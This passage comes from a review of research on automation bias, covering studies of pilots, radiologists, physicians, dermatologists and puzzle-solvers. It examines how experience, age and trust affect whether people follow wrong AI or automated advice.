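None of this affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only training reduced commission errors, while a second crew member and the word "Verify" made no detectable difference. Students who were told that they could check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average, and those who were told that they must check them followed 3.31. A third group, who were also taught about the two types of error and people's tendency to make them, followed 2.59.

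The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch instruments, which may have made them less useful, although real co-pilots have other duties too. A parallel NASA simulation with professional crews also found that automation bias persisted with two people in the cockpit. It had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot prevented some errors.

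The researchers had more hope for accountability, because people who expect to justify their decisions are less prone to many other biases. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports paired experiments, one with students and the other with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, according to the team's 1998 study, trying to make the pilots accountable had no significant effect. The benefit appeared only when the researchers compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Perhaps feeling accountable makes pilots check, or careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. Either way, a manager can't assume that telling people they are responsible for an AI's output will make them examine it.

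### Whether experience protects pilots

By 2009 Mosier had come to think that experience "can work against a pilot in the electronic cockpit". She based her argument on how expertise develops. A novice pilot works out when to begin a descent by combining calculations with what she sees outside. An experienced pilot looks through the window and recognises that the situation looks right. This recognition is fast and works well for judging distances, clouds and runways.

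Electronic displays call for slower, step-by-step comparison, because the same figure can mean different things in different modes. Mosier's example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode in which their setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, and it flew into a mountain. The two set-ups looked very similar, and a pilot who has seen many normal approaches may perceive another as normal even when one element is wrong. Mosier interprets the phantom memories of engine-fire indicators in the same way.

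The argument is a plausible interpretation of errors that experienced pilots made, but without a comparison between pilots with many flight hours and pilots with few, it can't establish that the more experienced pilots did worse. Comparing the pilots' results with the students' doesn't settle the question either, because the two groups did different tasks, and shutting down a supposedly burning engine is a much more serious decision than pressing the wrong button on a desktop simulator.

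The explanations Skitka gave Aviation Today would apply to beginners and veterans alike. People take mental short cuts, put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and tend to obey authority. They can come to see a computer as an authority if it seems cleverer than they are. Years of flying would not obviously remove any of these habits, and years of flying with reliable automation might even strengthen the habit of taking short cuts, since it is hard to give up one that has worked for years.

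Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and treated both problems as matters of attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it has worked well so far. They concluded that it occurs mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also causes errors among both novices and experts, and among teams as well as individuals, and they concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

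The training reduced automation bias but did not prevent it. Students who learned about the bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with the usual training, a worthwhile reduction, though they still followed more than two out of six. Finding the bias in both experts and novices shows that experts are not immune, but not whether they make fewer errors than novices, equally many or more. To answer that, researchers would have to give the same task and the same faulty aid to people with different amounts of experience.

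### Younger and older adults

Researchers studied age separately, mostly with volunteers doing everyday tasks. In *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system* (Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa, 2005), younger and older adults managed a simulated medication schedule with an imperfect decision aid. In the first experiment, they did simple arithmetic at the same time. Older adults trusted the aid more and were less confident in their own performance, but their trust tracked the aid's reliability about as well as younger adults' trust did.

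A second experiment with a similar task counted omission and commission errors. Older adults depended more on the aid and made more of these errors. They were also less sensitive to its failures, meaning they were worse at telling its wrong outputs from its right ones. This differs from being more willing to accept whatever the aid proposes, which a person can correct by becoming more sceptical, because scepticism alone doesn't help someone tell which outputs are wrong.

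Workload could produce such a difference. Checking an aid takes attention, and if the arithmetic uses more of an older person's attention, less is left for the medication schedule. Memory could also contribute, because the user has to remember one dose or time while comparing it with another.

Whether older users trust the aid too much is harder to judge. Suppose an older user would get 70% of the schedule right alone and the aid gets 80% right. Following the aid is then sensible for her, while a younger user who would get 90% right alone should overrule it more often. Older adults' greater dependence may therefore partly reflect an accurate view of their own performance, even though it leads them to miss more of the aid's failures.

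Workload affects younger and older adults differently. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), in *Understanding the effect of workload on automation use for younger and older adults*, gave people two tasks at once and an aid that was right 70% of the time. Both groups were able to double-check the aid. Heavier workload lowered both groups' performance. It also made younger adults more likely to act on the aid's alarms, including false ones, whereas older adults followed the aid at a fairly high rate whatever the workload. A comparison made under light workload could therefore understate how much younger people rely on automation when they are busy.

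These volunteers differ considerably from working professionals. Laboratory studies of ageing typically compare students with adults in their sixties and seventies, many of them retired. The older Greek teachers were 51 and over and still teaching. A professional in her fifties has had less time for her attention and memory to decline, and she is checking a kind of work she has done for decades, whereas participants of either age group in a medication experiment may have no expertise in the task. People who find a job too mentally demanding may also have already left it.

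The date of an experiment matters too, because older people's experience with computers has changed. A 70-year-old in a 2005 experiment was born around 1935 and may have spent most of a career without a computer on the desk, while a 55-year-old teacher in 2026 was born around 1971 and has probably used one for most of her working life. If unfamiliarity with computers explains some of the difference that Ho and colleagues found, that part of the difference should shrink as later generations reach the same age.

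Before AI advice became common, then, researchers had reason to expect that experience would do little to protect professionals against a faulty system, and some reason to expect that older users would miss more of its failures than younger ones. The age result among the Greek teachers seems to point the other way, but it concerns the label effect, while the laboratory studies counted missed failures.

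## Experiments with clinicians of different experience

Unlike the cockpit studies, medical experiments have given people with different amounts of experience the same cases and the same faulty advice, then counted how many wrong answers each group accepted. In most of these experiments, wrong advice misled the least experienced clinicians most. But a study of 140 radiologists found that experience predicted little, and in an older study a computer aid worsened the performance of the most skilled readers.

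Most of these experiments had no colleague's advice for comparison, so their results concern overreliance and not the label effect.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and the radiologist then chose one. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

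| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 69% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 45% |

The last two columns show the fall in accuracy in percentage points (absolute loss) and as a share of the starting accuracy (relative loss). All three groups started at about 80%, so the two measures give the same comparison. The very experienced radiologists lost much less accuracy than the others, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

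The radiologists had the AI's suggestion for every mammogram, so the two accuracy columns compare different images, not performance before and after seeing the AI's suggestions. Nobody knows how well each group would have done without help on the 12 mammograms where the AI was wrong. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% of those right and the very experienced 75%, the wrong suggestions would have lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 points, and the whole difference between the groups would be a difference in skill. The groups' similar accuracy on the other mammograms doesn't rule this out, because the AI had shown everyone the right answer.

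Dratsch and colleagues tested the groups against each other, which many studies fail to do. When the AI suggested a category that was too high, making the breast look more suspicious than it was, the inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than either of the other groups. This is better evidence of a subgroup difference than the accuracy figures alone, but it comes from 27 people, an average of nine per group. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes findings from simulated reading experiments like this one as "signals", which can suggest a hypothesis but can't establish it.

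### Swedish doctors and the three misleading images

The Swedish experiment on ear infections has the baseline that the mammography experiment lacks, because the participants diagnosed every eardrum image without the AI first. Hedman and colleagues divided them into medical students and three groups of physicians by years of clinical work. On the three images for which the fictitious AI was wrong, every group became less accurate:

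| Group | Accuracy without the AI | Accuracy with the wrong advice | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

This time the two measures rank the groups differently. The most experienced physicians lost the most percentage points, but they lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the students did. They were also the most accurate group both before and after, leading the students by 21 points without the AI and 19 points with it, so the wrong advice barely reduced the advantage of experience.

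Points lost is the better measure for a clinic that wants to know how many extra misdiagnoses a faulty system would cause. For every 100 images like these, the most experienced physicians made 20 fewer correct diagnoses when given wrong advice, and the students made 18 fewer. But this measure can make novices look resistant simply because they have fewer correct diagnoses to lose. A student who is right 35% of the time can lose at most 35 points, while a physician who is right 56% of the time can lose 56.

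With three possible diagnoses, random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The students' baseline on these three images was barely better than that, so many of the correct answers they gave up were probably guesses. But their final accuracy of 17% is well below chance, so the AI did steer them towards its wrong answers.

#### What an "automation bias" of 0.9 means

Hedman and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion about the most experienced physicians, writing that incorrect AI suggestions did not mislead them. They based it on a ratio that they call automation bias:

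ratio = correct first answers abandoned after wrong advice / correct first answers kept after wrong advice

The ratio across all participants was 174 / 148, or about 1.2. The researchers interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The most experienced physicians were the only group below 1, at 0.9.

But nothing special happens at 1. It is the point at which people abandon exactly half of their correct answers, and a group that the AI never misled would score 0. To see what a ratio means, it helps to convert it into a share:

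share abandoned = ratio / (1 + ratio)

The most experienced physicians gave up 47% (0.9 / 1.9) of their initially correct answers after seeing wrong advice, compared with 9% for participants overall when the AI agreed with them.

A companion ratio divides the wrong answers that people kept after right advice by those they corrected. Converting both ratios gives a fuller picture of each group:

| Group | "Automation bias" ratio | Correct answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
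|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 60% |

The share of correct answers abandoned falls steadily with experience, but the difference could be due to chance. The most experienced group had only about 57 correct first answers on the three images, and the students about 77. The 11-point difference between them is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in five. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because each participant contributed up to three of these answers and they all concern the same three images. The researchers report no test of whether the shares differ.

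The last column is based on far more answers, because the AI was right about 18 images. The most experienced physicians corrected about 60% of their mistakes after the AI gave the right answer, and the students about 48%, a difference of more than 2.5 standard errors on the same rough calculation. So the clearest advantage of experience in this study was recognising when the AI was right. Experienced physicians were not simply more stubborn, because a more stubborn group would have corrected fewer of its mistakes.

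The study can't separate experience from age, since the questionnaire recorded years of clinical work but not date of birth. The researchers acknowledge that years of clinical work are also an imperfect guide to experience with ears.

### Students, trainees and qualified clinicians

Other researchers have compared trainees with qualified professionals, which mixes the effects of experience and qualifications. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each looked at arm or hand X-rays from three patients and decided whether anything was wrong. The AI then showed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its diagnosis, followed by the diagnosis itself, given as yes or no with a confidence percentage.

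This study used a real AI system and its actual mistakes. The system had done well on its test images but correctly diagnosed only 12 of 21 patients from hospital X-rays. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. These are drops of 9.6 and 4.3 percentage points, or 16% and 6% of their starting accuracy. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the students were more susceptible to automation bias.

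The evidence for a difference is weak. The final figures for wrong diagnoses rest on 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the researchers did not test whether one group's loss was larger than the other's. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The published percentages give each patient equal weight, however many participants saw that patient. If every decision counts equally, the students' accuracy fell from 55% (81 of 146) to 49% (26 of 53), and the radiographers' from 61% (66 of 109) to 56% (22 of 39). These losses, about 6 points and 4 points, are hard to tell apart.

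Another problem with the starting figures is that participants gave their first answers one image at a time but their final answers about a patient's whole set of images. Some of the change may therefore come from having seen more images.

Better evidence of a difference is that the students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 33% of the time and the radiographers 19%, a statistically significant gap. But the extra switching doesn't seem to have helped the students when the AI was right, as they gained 13.0 points in those cases and the radiographers gained 14.7.

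#### Ten decisions about autism

The most striking difference between trainees and qualified clinicians comes from a preprint on diagnosing autism, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians the records of real children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. Eleven had completed their medical training and ten had not. Each clinician read four cases, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours in the text and suggested a diagnosis.

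| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 correct (69%) | 0 of 4 correct (0%) |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 correct (56%) | 4 of 6 correct (67%) |

The researchers compared the groups and found that whether the software was right or wrong mattered more for the trainees than for the qualified clinicians (a significant interaction, p = 0.031). They describe the qualified clinicians' behaviour as productive scepticism that could sometimes become excessive, since this group did no better when the software was right than when it was wrong.

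The right-hand column contains only ten decisions, four of them by trainees. If one of those four had been correct, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.15, and the interaction would not have been significant. The test also treats every decision as independent, although each participant made two with the software.

Those ten decisions concern two children, and one child's record contained a mistake. The researchers had meant to remove any mention of a diagnosis, but they left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Six of the ten decisions were about this child. Anyone who noticed the sentence could have overruled the software without clinical judgement, so resisting the wrong advice here may reflect careful reading more than medical skill. Both trainees who saw this case with the software got it wrong, as did two of the four qualified clinicians. Without the software,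 three of four trainees got it right, but neither of the two qualified clinicians did.

Other research agrees with this finding, which makes it more believable than ten decisions alone would. Leroy and colleagues cite a study of wound diagnosis in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced but did not eliminate agreement with wrong AI advice. Rainey and colleagues cite work by Goddard and colleagues on prescribing, in which experienced users were less likely to change their first decision. This could mean under-reliance as well as resistance to errors.

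### Studies in which seniority or skill did not protect

In a much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu and colleagues examined how AI changed the performance of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict whether the AI would help or harm a radiologist. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Whether the AI was right mattered a great deal, and its errors made the radiologists worse on a number of diagnoses.

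This is strong evidence against using seniority to predict how much a radiologist will benefit from AI overall. It is weaker evidence about who follows wrong advice, because the overall effect combines the gains from right advice with the losses from wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases. A newcomer's accuracy rises 10 points when the AI is right and falls 20 points when it is wrong, for a net gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. A veteran's accuracy rises 5 points when the AI is right and doesn't change when it is wrong, which is also a net gain of 4 points. A comparison of overall effects would show no difference between them, even though only the newcomer over-relied on the AI.

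In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), skill seemed to be a disadvantage. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. According to Requarth's *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026), the six most skilled readers detected a significantly smaller share of difficult cancers when they used the software, while the less skilled readers detected slightly more of the easier ones.

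A plausible explanation is that software of this kind tends to miss the same difficult cancers that most people miss, and a skilled reader who would have found one alone might take the absence of a mark as reassurance. That would be an omission error, which most experiments with planted advice can't detect because the AI in them always gives an answer. A less skilled reader would have missed the cancer even without the software.

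Still, Requarth uses the result as evidence that expertise offers little protection in general, and six readers are too few to support that. The reanalysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers searched the data for patterns and did not set out to test this one. If they judged skill partly from the unaided readings, some of the decline could also have come from chance. Some of the top scorers will have been lucky as well as skilled, and they would tend to do worse on the next set of readings with or without a computer.

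Fully qualified doctors can follow bad advice in large numbers. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 general practitioners pictures of skin lesions, followed by fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct choices of treatment plan by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. These results suggest that experience doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but they don't show whether less experienced doctors would have done worse on the same pictures.

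### Danish doctors and the AI label

A few medical experiments have varied the label on the advice, as the Greek experiment did. Rainey and colleagues cite one from 2021 by Gaube and colleagues, in which radiologists and less expert physicians were equally inclined to follow advice whether it supposedly came from a human or an AI. In another, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice as better when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a radiologist. Physicians who weren't experts in the task gained considerably from AI advice that came with markings on the X-ray. All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so the results can't show who is too ready to follow an AI.

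The largest recent label experiment found that doctors gave AI too little weight. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors about hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each doctor estimated the probability of infection for six patients, before and after seeing a positive or negative result for each. Half of the experiment used results from an AI tool that drew on the patient's medical history. The other half used results from a urine dipstick, a strip these doctors use routinely that changes colour when it detects signs of infection.

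The researchers told both groups that their result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of patients without one. Doctors changed their estimates by about 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by about 11 after an AI result, which is 41% less. If they had accepted the stated accuracy, they should have reacted the same way to both.

Comparing these changes with the correct ones requires a short calculation. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection (80%) as in one without (40%). A negative result is three times as likely in a patient without an infection (60%) as in one with it (20%). If a doctor starts at 50%, a positive result should move her to 67% and a negative one to 25%. On the researchers' estimates, doctors who started at 50% would have moved as follows:

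| Result | Correct estimate | Average with the dipstick | Average with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

With the dipstick, the doctors' estimates were nearly correct. With the AI, they reacted almost correctly to positive results but far too weakly to negative ones. This could matter for patients, because the doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to cancel a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

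The average combines two groups of doctors. About a third (34%) barely changed their estimates for most of the patients when the result came from the AI, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The rest reacted to a positive AI result as strongly as other doctors did to a positive dipstick. This disregard for the AI was milder than that of the German dermatologists, who almost ignored theirs. In written comments, doctors who disregarded the tool tended to express distrust of it or complain that they couldn't see how it worked. Those who used it were more likely to mention that it had data they lacked.

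#### Age, skill and technology in the clinic

Huang and colleagues then compared the doctors who used the AI's results with those who ignored them. Age, gender and familiarity with generative AI such as chatbots were not systematically related to using the AI. The doctors' average age was 50, close to that of the Greek teachers, and the researchers likewise compared those above the median age with those below it.

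The experiment found no age difference, but this is only moderate evidence that age doesn't matter. If about half of the 372 doctors saw the AI's results, each age group had roughly 90 doctors who saw them. The difference between the groups in the share who used the AI would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. So the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points in either direction, but probably not one of thirty.

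Skill made no clear difference either. The researchers used official records to compare the clinics on several measures of quality, such as how often patients were hospitalised with a urinary infection that good primary care might have prevented. None of these measures was related to using the AI. However, doctors who used it were more likely to work in clinics with many video and e-mail consultations and less likely to work in clinics that relied on the telephone. This somewhat resembles the Greek result for teachers who were confident with technology, but it describes what a clinic does rather than how a doctor rates her own skill. Using the AI more was also not a failing, because the experiment did not mark any result as right or wrong.

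The experiment also compared the AI tool with a dipstick, a physical test, so it measures algorithm aversion differently from studies that compare an AI with a person. Danish doctors have used dipsticks for years, but the AI tool was new to them. Some of the 41% may be a reaction to novelty, and doctors might be just as cautious about an unfamiliar blood test.

Doctors can give an AI's result too little weight when it stands alone but too much when a familiar test seems to confirm it. In a second part of the experiment, the doctors saw three more patients, this time with results from both the AI and the dipstick. Some were told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. They still changed their estimates as much as doctors who were told that the two results were independent, which means they counted the same evidence twice. Radiologists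 make similar errors in combining evidence.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in study size explain some of the disagreement. The biggest contrast between novices and experts comes from ten decisions about autism, and the next biggest from 27 radiologists. Among 259 Swedish participants, the difference in the share of correct answers abandoned was modest and uncertain, and among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, experience was not a reliable predictor. Small studies produce estimates that vary widely, and the largest estimates are the most likely to reach statistical significance and attract attention. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to be a proper test, but it is a reason to expect the true effect of experience to be smaller than the mammography figures suggest.

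Even the larger studies test only a small sample of the mistakes an AI can make. The Swedish participants gave 777 answers on images with wrong advice, but there were only three such images, one of which showed a severely deformed eardrum. If experienced physicians happen to have seen more deformed eardrums, they will seem to resist AI errors in general when they have only recognised an unusual condition. The pattern might change with three different images.

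Researchers who plant errors also choose how often the AI is wrong and how convincing its mistakes are. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. The radiographers and students used an AI that was wrong about nine of 21 patients, and both groups' trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study. People who have just seen an AI fail may check it more carefully, whatever their experience. A real AI's errors occur where the system is weak, and experienced people may or may not be strong in those areas.

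The difficulty of a case has a large effect on how much wrong advice can lower anyone's accuracy. In the Swedish study, the AI gave wrong advice on the three hard images, which participants diagnosed correctly 41% of the time without it, compared with 67% for the others. In the radiography study, the AI was wrong on the easier cases. Without help, participants were right 62% of the time on patients the AI got wrong and 49% on those it got right. Wrong advice is much easier to reject when the case seems clear, which may be why it lowered accuracy by only about 5 points overall among the radiographers and students, but by 16 among the Swedish participants.

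The difficulty of the cases can also determine which group seems more vulnerable to wrong advice. If a case is so hard that novices are guessing, wrong advice can barely lower their accuracy, but it can greatly lower the accuracy of experts who would otherwise have been right. The difficult cancers in the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues may be an example. If a case is easy for experts and moderately hard for novices, the experts will reject the wrong advice and the novices will do worse. With the same clinicians and the same AI, an experiment using such cases would show that experience protects, while one using very hard cases could show the opposite.

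Findings can also depend on how a study defines adopting advice. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) describes a medical experiment that measured participants' ability with practice questions and then recorded how often they adopted an AI's advice. One measure of adoption included cases in which the AI merely confirmed a participant's first choice, and an adjusted measure left those out. The paper reports that more able participants adopted less AI advice on the adjusted measure. The adjustment makes sense because able people agree with a good AI more often to begin with, and counting that agreement as adoption would make them look more deferential than they are.

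The planted-error and radiography studies agree most closely on final accuracy after wrong advice. In all four, the more experienced or more qualified group was more accurate, by 26 points among the radiologists reading mammograms, 19 among the Swedish participants, 15 in the radiography study and 67 in the very small autism study. These figures give hospitals a reason to prefer experienced clinicians for checking an AI's output. But in the Swedish study, which had the clearest baseline, the experienced group's advantage was just as large before the AI gave any advice, so it came from knowing more about eardrums rather than from deferring less.

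## Experiments on confidence with technology and knowledge of AI

The Greek teachers who rated their technological literacy highest left more of a harsh error uncorrected when they thought an AI had made it. One explanation is that people at ease with technology trust AI more, and that people who trust AI more miss more of its errors. Each step needs its own evidence, because these characteristics don't always go together. A nurse might be confident with technology but distrust her hospital's AI and do badly on a quiz about how such systems fail. Her confidence in her own clinical judgement is a separate characteristic too.

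### German dermatologists

Küper and colleagues ran the most direct test of technological confidence among professionals, with the 223 German dermatologists who almost ignored the AI. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists rated the lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating beside their own, and could then move the slider. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made its rating wrong on five randomly chosen images.

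The dermatologists made far more errors by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. They kept 1,245 wrong first judgements despite correct advice and abandoned 82 correct ones after wrong advice.

The imbalance arises partly because the AI was usually right, which gave the dermatologists more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. But they also ignored good advice at a higher rate than they followed bad advice. They kept a wrong judgement on 29 of every 100 images where the AI was right, and abandoned a correct one on 7 of every 100 where it was wrong. Their final judgements were right 65% of the time, only one percentage point better than their first ones. If they had always copied the AI, they would have been right 79% of the time.

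These counts treat all mistakes alike, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. The cut-offs also make the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were. A rating of a malignant lesion counted as correct only if it was above 60 out of 100, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after correct advice still counted as sticking with a wrong judgement. Such large moves can't have been common, however, because the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, compared with 0.32 to 0.48 in the pooled experiments on advice-taking.

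#### Liking technology and trusting the system

After the task, the dermatologists filled in the two questionnaires on technological confidence (affinity for technology and a feeling of control over it) and a third on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. They also rated their trust in the AI they had just used. Küper and colleagues estimated how the weight of advice changed with each extra point on these scales:

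| Characteristic | Change in weight of advice per point | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity for technology | −0.013 | 0.37 |
| Feeling of control over technology | −0.026 | 0.20 |
| Need for cognition | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Trust in this AI system | 0.05 | < 0.001 |

Neither measure of technological confidence predicted how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's rating. Both estimates are slightly negative, whereas the Greek result would suggest positive ones. A rough calculation from the p-value puts the true effect of one extra point of affinity between about −0.04 and +0.02. Dermatologists who like technology therefore probably do not follow AI much more than their colleagues do.

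Although hardly any dermatologists followed the AI, their reliance on it varied enough to show a clear but modest association with trust, which accounted for about 6% of the differences between them.

Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general also trusted this system more. Through that trust, they corrected more of their mistakes after right advice but also gave up more correct judgements after wrong advice. Trust therefore seems to have made them more willing to follow the AI without making them better at telling when it was right. Whether that helps patients depends on how often the AI is right. With this AI, more trust would have helped most of the dermatologists.

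These results count against the claim that professionals who are confident with technology accept more of what an AI tells them. They don't directly contradict the Greek experiment, because no dermatologist received advice labelled as a colleague's. Dermatologists who like technology might have given a colleague's advice even less weight, a label effect that this design can't detect.

An earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer had a different result. Members of the general public matched paintings to art periods, and both their affinity for technology and their feeling of control over it mattered. Küper and colleagues suggest that people without expertise in a task fall back on their attitude to technology, while professionals judge the advice by what they know of their field. That seems plausible, though the two experiments also had different stakes.

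#### More experience without more accuracy

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI a little less and relied on it less. Through lower trust, each extra year of experience reduced the weight of advice by about 0.001, or 0.02 over twenty years. Over the same twenty years, lower trust also raised the share of correct judgements they kept when the AI's advice was wrong by about two percentage points. Experience affected reliance in other ways too, so these figures understate its full effect.

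Unlike the experienced Swedish physicians who diagnosed ear infections, the experienced dermatologists were not detectably more accurate than their colleagues, before or after seeing the AI's rating. They were more confident, however, as measured by how close their first ratings were to the ends of the slider. Their greater reluctance to follow the AI therefore seems to have come more from confidence in their judgement than from greater accuracy. Dermatologists with up to five years of experience gained about as much from the AI's help (0.7 percentage points) as those with more (1.1 points).

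The researchers planned to analyse all these characteristics in a single model, but it fitted the data badly, so they analysed each one separately. The results therefore can't show whether experience would still matter among dermatologists with the same level of trust in technology. The dermatologists were also unpaid volunteers, most of whom had answered one e-mail to their professional association. They may have been more interested in AI than those who ignored the e-mail.

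### Trust in AI and wrong answers to puzzles

The AI barely influenced the dermatologists, so their experiment provides little evidence about people who rely on it heavily. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found much more overreliance in three experiments with 1,372 people. The participants were volunteers from a university laboratory's participant pool and an online platform, not professionals at work. They solved seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly.

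In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although the answer seems to be 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

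| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (the abstract rounds this to 15). These averages include the almost half of puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. When people did open it, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time.

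Not all of that 80% was overreliance in the strict sense, because some of the people who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people working alone, who got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Nobody answered before consulting the chatbot, so the experiment can't show who would have made the mistake anyway. The 14-point drop gives a better idea of the harm the wrong answers did.

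#### Who followed the wrong answers

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Each standard deviation of additional trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. For example, if one person followed 80% of the wrong answers, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher would follow about 93%. Trust also predicted following the chatbot in the second experiment and in the three experiments combined.

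But this association does not prove that trust caused people to accept wrong answers, because participants rated their trust after solving the puzzles. Someone who caught the chatbot making an elementary mistake had good reason to trust it less afterwards. The Greek teachers' ratings of the grader have the same problem.

Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition with a questionnaire and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a two-minute test. Both characteristics seemed to protect people. In the combined data, the accuracy of those who scored higher on either measure depended less on whether the chatbot was right.

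The results of the separate experiments are less consistent. In the first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence followed fewer wrong answers. People with a higher need for cognition opened the chatbot less often but, once they had opened it, were not detectably better at rejecting its mistakes. In the second experiment, neither characteristic predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but that test combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers. A more intelligent participant who accepted all the right answers and rejected all the wrong ones would follow the chatbot half the time, as would a less intelligent one who followed it at random.

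The puzzles test reasoning, so people with high fluid intelligence were better at the task itself and needed the chatbot less. Similarly, the experienced Swedish physicians knew more about eardrums and made fewer errors both with and without the AI. The result for fluid intelligence therefore does not show that intelligent or well-educated people in general would notice an AI's mistakes in subjects they do not know, such as a highly intelligent lawyer asking about plumbing.

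Shaw and Nave did not test whether age or technological ability made a difference, and they list both as subjects for future research. Their main analysis did not examine education either. Their experiments support a link between trust in AI and following its errors, but they neither confirm nor contradict the Greek findings about younger, more qualified or more technologically confident people.

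### Overrating one's own score

Using AI can make people more confident than their results justify. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to a chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Access raised accuracy by only about 5 points, averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers. Confidence did not fall detectably among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

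*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments from *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people worked on logic problems like those in the American law school entrance test. In the first, people who used an AI scored about 3 points above a benchmark but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Usually, the people who do worst on a test overrate themselves most. With the AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so the better participants overrated themselves about as much as the weaker ones.

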